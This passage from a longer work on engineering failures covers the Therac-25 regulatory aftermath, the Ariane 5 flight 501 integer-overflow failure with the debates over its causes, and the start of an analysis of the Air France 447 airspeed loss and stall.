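On 10 February the FDA asked AECL to advise its customers against using the Therac-25 for routine treatment. Doctors could still use it, with extreme caution, when a patient's need outweighed the risk. Canada's health authorities took similar action, and the advice remained in force until August. The FDA also stopped relying on corrections to the program and insisted on a hardware interlock for the turntable. An internal memo that month said the agency could not possibly find every way the software might fail. It already knew of two more problems: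 some editing keys could start the beam if the operator pressed them at the wrong moment, and the program silently replaced very low doses with values from a hidden table.

The hospitals had a large part in deciding what the repairs would include. In the summer of 1986 they had formed a user group, where they complained that AECL told them too little. AECL's representative answered that the company did not want to spread rumours. Some hospitals had already added their own safety hardware. The Vancouver clinic had fitted an interlock that checked the current from the electron gun. AECL called it redundant, although the machine at Tyler had run at X-ray current in electron mode.

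In March 1987 the users, AECL and the American and Canadian regulators attended a second meeting. Gordon Symonds, a Canadian official who had reviewed the machine in 1985, recalled that they reached a consensus in one day. The users drew up a ranked list of modifications, and AECL added three of the hardware changes to its plan. It refused to release the source code and said the computer's memory was too small to keep a log.

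Checking the repairs was difficult as well. That June, AECL sent test results that seemed to prove that its correction of the Tyler fault did not work. The company explained that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly. AECL issued the fifth and final revision of the plan on 21 July 1987. Its main safeguards were:

- the single-pulse hardware circuit proposed in the first plan
- an interlock on the magnet that bends the beam, so that X-ray mode works only with the target and flattener in place
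- a block on the beam when the turntable is in the field-light position or between positions
- a potentiometer, a sensor that tracks rotation, to show operators exactly where the turntable is
- a full stop after any dose-related fault, so that the operator has to enter the whole prescription again.

The magnet interlock guards against the combination that injured the Tyler patients, the block on the field-light position guards against a repeat of the second Yakima accident, and the pulse circuit guards against faults that nobody has found yet.

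Canadian investigators had asked for some of these changes before the last four of the six accidents. In September 1985 a consultant working for the Hamilton clinic's parent foundation recommended checking the turntable's position with a potentiometer that did not depend on the computer. That November, Canada's Radiation Protection Bureau requested such an interlock and asked that dose-rate faults stop the treatment completely. AECL instead cut the number of times an operator could press P to resume treatment from five to three.

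An independent position check would probably have prevented the second Yakima accident. It might not have helped at Tyler, where the turntable was in the electron position the operator had requested but the beam strength was wrong. A full stop after the first burst might have spared the first Tyler patient the second.

AECL's 1983 safety analysis had left uncertainty about software errors out of its calculation. Its later analysis, finished in November 1988, took software more seriously. An outside consultant inspected the parts of the program that controlled the most dangerous functions. For two of these functions, electron scanning and energy selection, the inspection found no errors but gave little confidence that there were none, so AECL added interlocks that worked without the computer.

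### Who had to report an accident

Since December 1984, federal rules had required manufacturers and importers to tell the FDA when they learned that one of their devices might have caused a death or serious injury. They also had to report malfunctions that could do so if they recurred. Hospitals did not have to report such problems to either the FDA or the manufacturer. As far as Leveson and Turner could determine, no report of the Marietta accident reached the FDA until after the accidents at Tyler.

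The reporting system worked badly for other devices as well. GAO told Congress in November 1989 that in any given year only about 25 per cent of the manufacturers the FDA expected to report had done so, though it could not accurately determine how many were breaking the rule. Leveson and Turner cite another GAO finding, that the FDA knew of less than 1 per cent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. In 1990 Congress required health-care facilities to report as well, to both the manufacturer and the FDA.

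The official record of the Therac-25 recall is uncertain. GAO printed an FDA database entry indicating that the manufacturer, AECL, had filed no report, but Leveson and Turner say AECL filed one in April 1986. The entry is probably wrong or incomplete. GAO had not independently checked the database and had found other mistakes in it.

If hospitals had been required to report injuries, the FDA might have learned of the Marietta case in the summer of 1985. An injury on the same model seven weeks before Hamilton would have given officials a reason to question AECL's explanation. But more reports would not have been enough, because the agency knew about a problem at Hamilton and still put the resulting recall in Class II, the category for products likely to cause only temporary or reversible harm, or very unlikely to cause serious harm. That hardly fitted the damage to the Hamilton patient's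 hip. The FDA moved the machine to Class I, the most serious category, only in 1987.

### Coding error, interface or organisation

Leveson and Turner name four contributing factors. AECL had no procedure for following through on reported incidents. It trusted the software so much that it removed hardware interlocks. AECL also believed unrealistic risk assessments, and its software engineering was presumably below an acceptable standard. Leveson and Turner consider the specific coding errors less important than a design in which one such error could kill. They call the user interface "a side issue" in the accidents, despite the attention it has attracted.

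Others have drawn different lessons. The FDA's recall record lists two software defects as the cause. Sarin stresses rigorous testing, failure analysis and trained software engineers in an abstract of the article for teaching engineering ethics. Ed Miller of the FDA put the interface first in his list of lessons, because making a machine as easy as possible to use may conflict with making it safe.

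Miller has a good case. Without the return-key shortcut, the operator at Tyler would have had to retype the whole prescription, and the fault might never have appeared. The P key then made several overdoses worse by letting operators turn the beam straight back on.

But a better screen would not have removed the danger. No message could have warned of an overdose while the saturated ion chambers were giving low readings. The second Tyler patient died after a single burst, which ended before the operator could respond. Calling the interface "a side issue" is too dismissive, given how much it added to some of the doses, but Leveson and Turner are right that the basic hazard lay elsewhere.

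Blaming the code has a similar weakness. Correcting the two errors was necessary, but the FDA kept finding other problems in the same program. Leveson doubts that standard tests would have caught even the known errors, because the design was so complex. Better-trained programmers might have avoided these errors by writing a simpler program.

AECL's failure to follow up reports explains why the accidents went on for so long better than the code or the interface does, although a serious investigation in 1985 might also have failed to find the cause. Running the machine did not reveal it at Hamilton, or at Yakima in 1987. After Yakima, however, AECL spent a week checking the hardware, then examined the software and found the counter error. It could have examined the software two years earlier. AECL also did not need a diagnosis to make the machine safer, since the consultant at Hamilton recommended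 an independent safeguard without knowing what had gone wrong.

### Leveson's view thirty years later

In 2017 Leveson reviewed these lessons again and found little progress. Engineers were still replacing hardware interlocks with software, or putting the remaining ones under software control. Companies still assumed that reused software was safe because it had already been used extensively. Nearly all standards for safety-critical software focused mainly on whether programs met their requirements, and too little on whether those requirements were safe.

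Logging had clearly improved by 2017. The Therac-25's computer had little room for logs, but they had since become common, and the difficulty now was to spot a growing risk in all the data before an accident. Interfaces had become more sophisticated, but Leveson had reviewed several with unsafe features. Some let operators switch off alarms without showing that they were off, so a new operator could easily assume they were working. She recommends making it easy to reach or stay in a safe state and hard to enter a dangerous one.

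Leveson called the FDA's original response impressive, as she and Turner had in 1993, but thought its later follow-through was weak and put more emphasis on reporting accidents with linear accelerators than on preventing them. Even the praise for the original response needs qualifying, because although FDA staff asked searching questions, the machines stayed in use for nine months after the agency had declared them defective, and another patient received an overdose. Stopping the machines would also have hurt cancer patients who depended on them, and Leveson and Turner acknowledge that there is no simple answer.

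Radiation overdoses had also continued. Leveson cites a 2010 series of newspaper articles and says many more cases followed, some involving operators who could not see or react to error messages. Her article shows that similar mistakes persisted, but it gives no accident rates, so readers can't tell from it whether treatment had become more or less dangerous.

Leveson most sharply criticises numerical risk assessments like the one AECL used to reassure Yakima. She proposes SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, as an alternative. It bases decisions on verifiable evidence and does not accept probabilities of future events. The Navy started it after losing the submarine Thresher in 1963. Until then it had lost one submarine every three years on average, a rate that would have meant about 18 more losses over the next 54 years. According to Leveson, it lost none in the programme.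 SUBSAFE changed much more than the use of probabilities, so we cannot tell from its record how much that one rule contributed.

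## Ariane 5: how software that worked on Ariane 4 destroyed the new rocket

AECL made an old software error lethal by leaving out the hardware that had contained it. The engineers of Ariane 5 did something similar without removing anything, when they put Ariane 4's guidance software into a rocket that gained horizontal speed much faster.

The first launch, flight 501, carried the four Cluster science satellites of the European Space Agency (ESA). Nobody was hurt. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, estimated that the failure cost about 1.9 billion French francs (370 million dollars) and delayed the programme by a year. De Dalmau and Gigou reported in *Ariane-5*, an article from ESA's Ariane department, that search teams recovered most parts of the satellites, but none of the four could fly again.

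### From ignition to break-up

Steering a rocket requires knowing which way it is pointing and how fast it is moving. On Ariane 5, each guidance unit had laser gyroscopes to measure rotation and accelerometers to measure changes in speed. The unit's own computer converted these measurements into angles and velocities and sent them to the rocket's main computer, which steered by swivelling the nozzles of the two solid boosters and the main engine. A second guidance unit ran alongside the active one as a back-up.

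Before launch, a guidance unit must find the vertical and the direction of north, a process called alignment. It does this by sensing gravity and the Earth's rotation, and the calculation assumes that the rocket is standing still in a known place. Once the rocket moves, the alignment function treats the motion as sensor error, so its results are meaningless.

The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board counted time from H0, the command to ignite the main engine. The guidance units entered flight mode at H0 − 3 seconds, and the alignment function was set to run for the next 50 seconds, until H0 + 47. The rocket lifted off about 7 seconds after H0, so the function was due to run for about the first 40 seconds of flight.

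One of its results was a number called BH, for "horizontal bias", which indicated how precise the alignment was. BH depended on the horizontal velocity the unit sensed. Ariane 5 accelerates hard at the start and follows a different path from Ariane 4, so its horizontal velocity builds up five times as fast.

The software calculated BH as a 64-bit floating-point number, a format similar to scientific notation that can hold very large values. It then converted BH to a 16-bit signed integer. Sixteen bits allow 2^16 = 65,536 values, which in this format are the whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. At H0 + 36.7 seconds, BH in the back-up unit became too large for the 16-bit integer.

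The Therac-25's counter returned to zero without warning when it overflowed, but Ariane's processor detected the problem and raised an exception, a signal that the program cannot carry on normally. The back-up unit then shut down, as it was programmed to do after an exception. About a twentieth of a second later, the active unit did the same. The main computer should then have switched to the back-up, but the back-up had already stopped in the previous 72-millisecond data cycle.

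As the active unit failed, it sent a diagnostic pattern to the main computer, which treated it as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned until it met the air at an angle of more than 20 degrees, and aerodynamic forces tore the boosters from the main stage. This triggered the self-destruct system, as designed, about 39 seconds after H0, when the rocket was 4 kilometres up and 1 kilometre from the launch pad.

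The alignment function would have switched itself off at H0 + 47 seconds, only 10.3 seconds after the first unit failed. The board found no other fault that would have ended the flight. It noted pressure swings in the equipment that moved the main engine's nozzle, but judged them unrelated to the accident. De Dalmau and Gigou attributed them to buffeting by the air.

According to de Dalmau and Gigou, the rocket was flying slightly slower than predicted but within its specification, at Mach 0.53 instead of Mach 0.56 after 30 seconds. A rocket that flew exactly as planned would probably have failed too, and perhaps slightly earlier.

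### Why the alignment function was still running

The 50-second period came from a requirement that was more than ten years old. On Ariane 4, the guidance units entered flight mode at H0 − 9 seconds, and at H0 − 5 seconds the launcher began operations that would take several hours to reset. If controllers halted the countdown between those two points, they could still hope to launch the same day, but a normal alignment took 45 minutes or more and the launch window might close. So the engineers kept the alignment function running for 50 seconds, the time the ground equipment needed to take back full control. Controllers used this feature once, on flight 33 in 1989.

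Even on Ariane 4, then, the function had no use after lift-off. A fixed timer was enough to cover a late halt, and nobody made the function stop when the rocket left the ground. The board questioned running it in flight even on a rocket that still had the old requirement.

Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need the feature, but the programme kept it "for commonality reasons". The board presumed that engineers had thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4 unless they had to. This policy had some merit, because any change to a program can introduce a new error. But the software had worked well on a different rocket, and none of the reviews considered what the alignment function might do during an Ariane 5 flight.

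### Seven risky conversions

A programmer can protect a conversion by adding instructions for handling a number that does not fit, such as replacing it with the largest value that does. These instructions take processor time. The board was told that engineers had left some conversions unprotected because the target was for the guidance computer to use at most 80 per cent of its capacity.

The engineers analysed every operation that could raise an exception and found seven variables that might cause this kind of error. They protected four and left the other three, including BH, unprotected because they reasoned that each was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

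On Ariane 4, BH did have a margin, and a rough calculation gives an idea of its size. Suppose that BH grew in proportion to horizontal velocity. Ariane 5 reached the limit about 30 seconds after lift-off, when Ariane 4 would have been at about a fifth of it. If the velocity built up steadily, Ariane 4 would have reached

1/5 × 40/30 ≈ 0.27

or 27 per cent of the limit, by the time the function switched off. If the velocity grew with the square of time, the figure would be about 36 per cent. Either way there was plenty of room.

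But the engineers do not seem to have worked this out. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the three unprotected variables. It also found that, when the engineers made the decision, nobody fully understood what values BH could take in flight. They were right about Ariane 4 but had not shown why, so there was no calculation to repeat with the figures for Ariane 5.

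The source code did not mention the reasons for leaving BH unprotected. They were somewhere in the project's huge documentation, which in the board's view had obscured them from outside reviewers, though not deliberately. Project partners at several contractual levels had agreed to the decision, but the assumption behind it was hidden from any engineer who later read the conversion, because nothing in the code showed that it depended on how the rocket flew.

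It is hard to say whether the saving in processor time was justified, because the board did not say how much time three more checks would have taken. Spare capacity helps a computer finish urgent work on time, so a target of this kind is sensible. Le Lann asked how engineers had arrived at 80 per cent and what exactly it guaranteed, but the board did not explain either point.

### The missing trajectory

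The partners also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the requirements and specification for the guidance units. The board considered this omission even more important than the lack of trajectory data in the analysis of the variables, but it did not report why the partners agreed to it. *Critique of "The lessons of Ariane"* (Garlington, 1997) explains that the partners assumed the two rockets' flight profiles were not significantly different. This explanation is plausible, but it is an inference.

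Without the trajectory, the supplier could not have checked whether BH would stay below 32,767. The supplier also did not have to tell anyone about this limit, and the guidance unit's specification did not list the restrictions on its use that followed from how engineers had built it. If the specification had included a line such as "the unit will fail if horizontal velocity exceeds this value in the first 40 seconds of flight", the engineers responsible for the whole rocket, who had the trajectory, could have checked it against the limit in minutes. The board thought that such a declaration would have revealed the mismatch and should be compulsory for every mission-critical device.

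### Why the units shut down

The specification required a guidance unit to respond to any exception by reporting the failure to the rest of the rocket, storing the details in permanent memory and stopping its processor. This is reasonable when a processor is broken, because a faulty unit may send dangerously wrong data and a healthy one is standing by. In this case, both processors were healthy but stopped because of a number that nobody needed. Neither could restart in flight, because a unit that has lost track of the rocket's orientation cannot easily calculate it again.

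The exception concerned only the alignment function, so the software could have ended that task and let navigation continue. The board suggested that the computers could have kept providing their best estimates of the rocket's attitude (its orientation).

The main computer's misreading of the diagnostic pattern as flight data was a separate weakness. Le Lann argued that the main computer should handle flight data and error messages in separate tasks, so that it could not confuse them. He conceded that this would not have saved flight 501. With both guidance units lost, the main computer had no correct information to steer by.

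Le Lann thought using two identical units was a mistake. He argued that engineers should rely on identical units only if they can prove the units contain no design faults. Otherwise, they should use units of different designs, which are less likely to fail for the same reason. Different designs might have helped here, because another team might have used a larger number format or handled the exception differently. But that team would have worked from the same specification, which left out the Ariane 5 trajectory, and could have made the same assumption about BH.

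### The tests that left out the real units

Ariane 5's engineers tested the flight control system in stages, from single pieces of equipment up to the whole system. At each stage, they aimed to check whatever the previous one could not cover.

The supplier tested the guidance unit rigorously against environmental conditions beyond those expected on Ariane 5, but nobody tested it with Ariane 5's countdown, flight sequence and trajectory. No laboratory can reproduce the long, steady acceleration of a launch, but engineers could have put the unit on a turntable that imitated the rocket's rotations and fed it accelerometer signals calculated from the planned flight. The board concluded that this test, whether run by the supplier or during acceptance, would have exposed the fault.

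The second chance came at a simulation facility run by the Industrial Architect, the company responsible for the overall system. Its engineers simulated complete flights many times, including some with abnormal weather or equipment failures. In these closed-loop tests, the main computer moved the simulated nozzles, the simulated rocket responded, and its new motion went back to the computer as sensor data. Much of the equipment was real, but specially written software modules replaced the two guidance units. According to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), a press release on the board's findings, the simulations did not take the alignment function into account. Engineers used the real units only in some simpler tests, which the board understood to have covered electrical connections and basic communication.

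The original plan had been to include the real units and replace the signals from their gyroscopes and accelerometers with simulated ones. In 1992 the programme abandoned this plan for four reasons:

- Engineers should be able to regard the units as fully qualified by the equipment tests.
- The electronics that generated the test signals could not match the precision of the real sensors, on which the navigation software depended.
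- The facility could simulate failures of the units only with a model, not with real equipment.
- The real units worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the facility in steps of 6, which would have complicated the connection and might have made the simulation less precise still.

The board accepted all four reasons as technically valid but still thought the decision risky. A system test should show whether the parts work together in the intended rocket, so it was better to give up some accuracy than to leave out the units. Engineers could demonstrate the precision of the guidance by analysis and computer simulation. A test hardly needs precise signals to expose an overflow like this one. If BH was heading past 32,767, a small error in the simulated acceleration would only have changed when the units stopped.

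The first reason was the most damaging because the system testers relied on equipment tests whose specification left out the trajectory. The engineers at the simulation facility had the trajectory but no real guidance unit to test with it. After the accident, investigators ran the guidance software on a computer with the actual trajectory of flight 501, and it failed in the same way. The board was a little more cautious about the system tests than about the equipment test, writing that the system tests "could" have detected the failure if they had included the guidance units.

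The reviews also missed the error, although they involved all the main partners and outside experts and caught thousands of other problems. The board acknowledged that a design error like this is not easy to find, but it called the review process a contributory factor because the reviewers had not fully analysed the software's limits or noticed that the tests could not reveal them.

### What the board recommended

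Most of the board's 14 recommendations correspond to one of these decisions. The right-hand column below lists the measures that ESA announced four days after the report's date, and the later ones that de Dalmau and Gigou described.

| What had happened | What the board recommended | What ESA planned |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment function ran during the flight | Switch it off immediately after lift-off, and run nothing in flight that the flight does not need | Switch off or block the function after lift-off |
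| Three conversions relied on an assumption missing from the code | Find all such assumptions, check the range of every variable, and give the documents that justify the code as much attention as the code | Register all the flight limits of the software |
| The specification omitted the trajectory | Include trajectory data in specifications and test requirements | Test whether the units can cope with the whole range of flight conditions |
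| Any exception shut the unit down | Never let a sensor stop sending its best available data; where possible, confine an exception to the task that caused it | No processor shutdown when the unit detects a fault |
| Simulated guidance units replaced the real ones | Use as much real equipment as possible, with realistic data, and simulate the complete flight before every mission | Use real equipment wherever possible, and run real trajectories on the units' electronics |
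| The reviewers did not find the problem | Include people from outside the project, and examine the substance of each argument | Bring outside software experts into the project reviews |

The recommendation about sensors is the most debatable. Garlington pointed out that continuing to send data might hide the random hardware faults that the original rule protected against, and that the board had not said how a unit should calculate its best estimate. A unit with a broken gyroscope could send the main computer wrong data while the healthy back-up went unused. The recommendation makes most sense if the unit also warns the main computer of the fault, so that the computer can switch to the back-up and use the doubtful data only if no back-up is available.

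The board also asked for clearer lines of authority between the partners. According to De Dalmau and Gigou, the programme had treated each piece of equipment and its software as a single item. The software inside a guidance unit was therefore studied in less detail than the flight program, and too little was known about how it might affect other software in the rocket. ESA and its partners turned the recommendations into a plan of more than 40 actions and gave the Industrial Architect the new role of Software Architect. That company now helped review every component that contained software and had to approve its definition and test plan.

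### Would a contract in the code have prevented it?

Engineers and computer scientists soon disagreed over what kind of mistake this had been. In *Design by Contract*, Jézéquel and Meyer (1997) concluded that the error lay in reusing a piece of software without a precise statement of the conditions under which it worked. They considered other explanations, but thought that the programme was competent and carefully managed, that the programming language, Ada, could have handled the exception, and that no amount of testing can cover everything.

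Their remedy was design by contract, a method in which each routine states what must be true when another part of the program calls it (the precondition) and what it guarantees in return (the postcondition). In Eiffel, a programming language that Meyer designed, the conversion of BH would have started with a precondition like this:

horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias

Jézéquel and Meyer thought this would probably have saved the rocket. The program could have checked the condition automatically during tests and even in flight, although they doubted that the processor had time to spare for in-flight checks. Most importantly, they expected quality assurance staff to read the condition and check it against every use of the routine, which would have shown at once that Ariane 5 did not comply.

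Their account of the failure contains some mistakes. They called the original number an integer, but it was a floating-point number. They also thought the exception had crashed the software because nothing handled it. In fact, the specification required the shutdown, and the main computer kept running and steered with false data. More seriously, they claimed that the analysis of BH had been right for Ariane 4 and that engineers need not check for something they have proved cannot happen, but the board found no such proof.

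Garlington, who had worked on flight control software for the F-16 and F-22 fighters, objected that contracts would have been neither sufficient nor necessary. For the precondition to work as documentation, he argued, five things had to go right:

- The programmers had to include the condition and get it right.
- The reviewers had to have the right expertise.
- They had to read the code itself and not just other documents.
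- They had to pick out this condition from a great many others.
- They had to have the Ariane 5 flight data.

"Probably" is a strong claim when five conditions must all hold. If they were independent and each had a four-in-five chance, the chance of all five holding would be only about one in three (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). Each would need a chance of at least 87 per cent to make success more likely than not. The conditions are not independent, since a programme that took contracts seriously would probably have chosen better reviewers too. But the last condition was almost certainly not met at the supplier, because the partners had agreed to leave out the trajectory.

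Garlington also found faults in the proposed precondition. It applied to a routine that converts one integer into another, so the actual conversion would have failed before the program reached the check. It also set no lower limit, although a large negative number would have overflowed too. These slips in a short magazine article are easy to correct, but they show that people can write a contract incorrectly even when they know what the accident was.

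Contracts would not have helped in the tests or in flight. Tests with Ariane 4 data would not have violated a contract's condition, and the programme did not run the units with Ariane 5 data. In flight, a violated condition would have raised an exception, and on flight 501 an exception shut the unit down.

Garlington replied that contracts were not necessary to find the fault, because a test of the complete system would have revealed it in the existing code. The fault appeared in a normal flight with no other failure, and nobody could have overlooked two guidance units shutting down. The board's simulations support his claim. But his comparison is a little unfair to Jézéquel and Meyer, because he assumes that the programme's testing and specifications would have stayed the same when he judges contracts, yet his own remedy is to change the testing.

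Robert Dewar, an advocate of Ada, also thought the claim for Eiffel was unjustified. He argued that almost any extra care at this point would have prevented the crash, and that no language can force people to do things right. Jézéquel published Dewar's comments with a reply of his own, then partly retreated, writing that contracts by themselves were neither sufficient nor necessary and that the important thing is to check a component's specification before reusing it in a new setting.

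The board's position supports this weaker form of Jézéquel and Meyer's argument. The board also wanted the unit's limits recorded, but in the system specification, where the engineers who had the trajectory would have seen them. In Eiffel, the limit would have been in the code, which those engineers might never have opened.

### Software or system engineering?

Le Lann, a researcher at the French computer science institute INRIA, objected to the word "software" in the board's conclusion, which blamed "specification and design errors in the software". He argued that the programmers had correctly implemented what they were given. How large BH can become depends on how the rocket flies, a question of physics that programmers cannot settle. If engineers had built the same 16-bit conversion into a chip, the rocket would still have exploded, and the board would have had to call it a hardware error.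 In his view, the faults lay in system engineering, the work of dividing a system into parts and specifying each part so that together they do what the customer needs.

This is a good argument, and ESA partly agreed with it. In its press release, ESA acknowledged shortcomings in "the system approach concerning the software", and its reform gave the company in charge of the whole system a say over the software in each part. But Le Lann was too quick to clear the software side of blame. The decision to leave BH unprotected involved partners at several levels, and a programmer who converts a number to a smaller format can surely ask how large it can get. He also mistook BH for a value that determined the movements of the nozzles, when according to the board it only indicated alignment precision. He complained that the board's recommendations dealt almost exclusively with software engineering,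 although they include putting the trajectory in the specification, testing the complete system and reorganising the cooperation between the partners.

Le Lann went further in a later, shorter piece, *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, and named a single cause. The alignment function ran after lift-off on a rocket that did not need it, and only an engineer who knew the design of Ariane 5 could have pointed this out. Without that function, there would have been no overflow. He joked that flight 501 had tested an imaginary "Ariane 4.5", halfway between the two rockets, and noted that flights 502 and 503 flew with the function blocked after lift-off. *The Ariane 5 Failure*, a web page from Peter Ladkin's research group at Bielefeld University, called his argument compelling and said the group's own causal diagram supported it.

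Switching off the alignment function would have saved flight 501, but so would protecting the conversion or keeping the processors running. Le Lann chose the alignment function because it comes first in the chain of causes, which makes it a neat explanation but a poor guide to prevention. Switching it off would have left two other unprotected variables in the software, and an unexpected value in either might have shut down both units. Le Lann himself had warned in 1996 that faults of this kind could destroy a later flight.

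Bashar Nuseibeh of Imperial College London collected the competing explanations in *Ariane 5* (1997). Programmers blamed the unprotected conversion, designers the shutdown rule, requirements engineers the unneeded function, testers the missing tests and project managers the weak reviews. Nuseibeh thought they were all correct. A colleague of his pointed out that the people making these claims were researchers. Engineers who did such work for a living were much less keen to accept the blame. The researchers' remedies also tended to match their own interests. Meyer, for example, was promoting Eiffel, and Le Lann was developing a method for proving system designs correct.

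Nuseibeh added his own diagnosis, poor risk management. Leaving BH unprotected had settled a conflict between robustness and processor load. He thought the decision was correct at the time but became wrong when the requirements changed, because nobody reviewed it. Calling the original decision correct is generous, given how little analysis the board found behind it. But the lack of review fits the evidence well and explains, as the other diagnoses do not, how careful people could approve each step and still lose the rocket. Nuseibeh concluded that a project must keep reviewing its risks as its requirements change. On Ariane 5, reviewers would first have had to find the decision, and nothing in the code showed that anyone had made one.

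## Air France 447: what the automation showed the pilots, minute by minute

Ariane 5 had no crew to take over when its guidance units stopped, but an airliner does. An Airbus A330's computers therefore disconnect the autopilot and leave the flying to the pilots when they no longer have consistent airspeed readings. On flight 447 this happened at 02:10:05 UTC, while the aeroplane was level at 35,000 feet with both engines working normally. All its airspeed displays were correct again about a minute later, but the aeroplane hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

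### Pitot probes and airspeed

A Pitot probe is a small tube that faces forward into the airflow. Air rams into it, so the pressure inside (the total pressure) is higher than the pressure of the surrounding air (the static pressure), which other sensors measure. Below the speed of sound, the two are related by

total pressure / static pressure = (1 + 0.2M²)^3.5

where M is the Mach number, the aeroplane's speed as a fraction of the speed of sound. At Mach 0.8, a normal cruising speed, the total pressure is about 52 per cent above the static pressure. At Mach 0.3 it is only 6 per cent above.

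The A330 has three probes, one each normally supplying the captain's display on the left, the copilot's display on the right and a standby instrument. Heaters and drain holes keep the probes clear of ice and water, but in some high clouds ice crystals bounce off the outside of a probe and collect inside the tube faster than the heater can melt them. The pressure in the tube then drops towards the static pressure, and the speed reading drops with it, usually for a minute or two. In an example the BEA worked out, a true speed of 272 knots appears as 97 knots. The altitude reading also falls by about 300 feet, because the computers use the Mach number to correct the static pressure.

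The flight control computers compare the three speeds and normally use the middle one, so one faulty probe does no harm. But ice in a single cloud can block two or three probes at once, which is a common-cause failure.

### Angle of attack and stall

A wing's lift depends on its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. A larger angle gives more lift, but only up to a critical point. Beyond that point the wing stalls, meaning that the air no longer follows its upper surface, lift falls and drag rises steeply. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose until the angle is small again, and the aircraft loses height in the process.

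The angle of attack is easy to confuse with pitch, the angle between the nose and the horizon. In level cruise, flight 447 had its nose about 2.5° up and so an angle of attack of about 2.5°. When the recording ended, the nose was 16.2° up, but the aeroplane was falling at 10,912 feet per minute, or about 108 knots, while moving forward at 107 knots. Its path therefore sloped downwards at about 45°. If we ignore the wind, the angle of attack was roughly

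16° + 45° = 61°

although the nose was as high as in a steep climb.

At cruising altitude and Mach 0.8, the normal angle of attack is only about 1.5° below the angle that sets off the stall warning, according to the BEA. That margin equals about 40 knots of speed.

### What alternate law takes away

Pilots fly the A330 with sidesticks, small joysticks beside their seats. Computers convert stick movements into movements of the control surfaces, using sets of rules that Airbus calls control laws. In normal law, the aeroplane will not stall even if a pilot holds the stick fully back, because the computers keep the angle of attack below the critical point.

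When the flight control computers detect certain faults, they switch to a simpler control law. On Flight 447, they switched to a version called alternate 2B, which applies when they have rejected all three airspeed sources.

| | Normal law | Alternate 2B law |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the stick forwards or back | Commands a load factor (the g-force) | The same |
| Moving the stick sideways | Commands a rate of roll | Moves the roll controls directly |
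| Limit on load factor | Yes | Yes |
| Protection against flying too fast or too slowly | Yes | No |
| Protection against a stall | The computers limit the angle of attack | A warning only |
| Limit speeds on the display | Yes | No |

Alternate 2B also removes a cue that pilots have on conventional aeroplanes, where they have to pull the stick further back as the aeroplane slows towards a stall. In alternate 2B, the computers hold the flight path without that extra pull, so if the engines deliver too little thrust, the aeroplane can slow down and stall without anyone touching the stick. The BEA thought this might have made the approaching stall harder to recognise.

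### From the disconnection to the sea

The captain left for his rest break at about 2 h 02, leaving two copilots at the controls. The pilot flying, on the right, had 2,936 flying hours, and the pilot monitoring, on the left, had 6,547. At about 2 h 08 they turned 12° to the left, probably to avoid something on the weather radar, and slowed slightly to Mach 0.8. The turbulence was light.

The table follows the BEA's final report. A dash means that the report gives no figure or remark for that moment.

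| Time | Altitude | Speed shown | Angle of attack | Control inputs | Alarms | Crew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 35,000 ft | Left: about 275 kt, soon falling to 60 | About 2.5° in cruise | Large inputs to left and right; nose up | Autopilot disconnection | "I have the controls" |
| 2:10:10 to 2:10:16 | Climbing | Left wrong | Briefly above the warning threshold | Nose rising towards 11° | Two stall warnings, each under a second | "What is that?", then "we've lost the speeds" |
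| 2:10:36 | About 37,000 ft, climbing | Left: 223 kt, correct again; standby wrong | – | Nose down, but not enough | Altitude alert | "according to all three you're climbing" (shortly before) |
| 2:10:51 | About 37,500 ft, climbing | Left correct; right and standby wrong | 6° | Full thrust; nose up | Continuous stall warning | "I'm in TOGA, right?" (TOGA is full thrust) |
| About 2:11:06 | Near its peak of 38,000 ft | 185 kt on all three | Rising; 16° at the peak | Nose up | Stall warning | – |
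| 2:11:42 | About 35,000 ft, falling at 10,000 ft/min | Becoming invalid | Above 40° | Stick fully left and nose up for about 30 s | Stall warning stops | "I don't have control of the plane at all" (just before) |
| 2:12:02 | About 31,500 ft | None valid | About 40° | Thrust at idle | – | "I have no more displays" |
| About 2:12:17 | – | Valid again | Lower, but above 35° | Nose down | Stall warning returns | – |
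| 2:13:32 to 2:13:47 | Approaching 10,000 ft | – | Above 35° when valid | Both sticks at once | Stall warning on and off | "go ahead you have the controls" |
| 2:14:28 | Sea level | – | About 61° (estimated above) | – | "Sink rate" and "pull up" from 2:14:17 | – |

As the autopilot disconnected, a gust rolled the aeroplane 8.4° to the right in two seconds. The pilot flying corrected too strongly, and his own inputs kept the wings rocking. At the same time, he pulled the nose up. When the BEA later simulated the flight without any stick inputs, the aeroplane rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude changed little.

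The climb reached 7,000 feet per minute, which the engines could not have sustained. The aeroplane was trading speed for height. If thrust and drag balance, the height gained is

(v₁² − v₂²) / 2g

where v₁ and v₂ are the true speeds before and after, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. In the thin air at this height, true speed is much higher than the speed on the display. The 275 knots before the climb correspond to about 237 metres per second, and the 223 knots at 2:10:36 to about 206. The formula gives roughly 700 metres, or 2,300 feet, and the aeroplane had in fact climbed about 2,000. Most of the missing speed had therefore gone into height. Some of the rest probably went because the autothrust had also disconnected, which left the engines at 84 per cent of their rated fan speed when level flight needed 95.

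The monitoring pilot noticed the climb and twice told his colleague to go back down (Lacagnina, *Sustained Stall*, AeroSafety World, 2012). The pilot flying agreed and lowered the nose, which slowed the climb but did not stop it. At about 2:10:49 the aeroplane was fairly steady, with its nose pitched up a little above 6° and an angle of attack just under 5°. Two seconds later the stall warning began, and the pilot flying pulled the nose up again.

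The aeroplane shook as it stalled. Meanwhile, the automatic trim moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, from 3° to 13° nose-up in about a minute, and it stayed there until the end of the flight. Lacagnina describes this as a response to the continued backward pressure on the stick.

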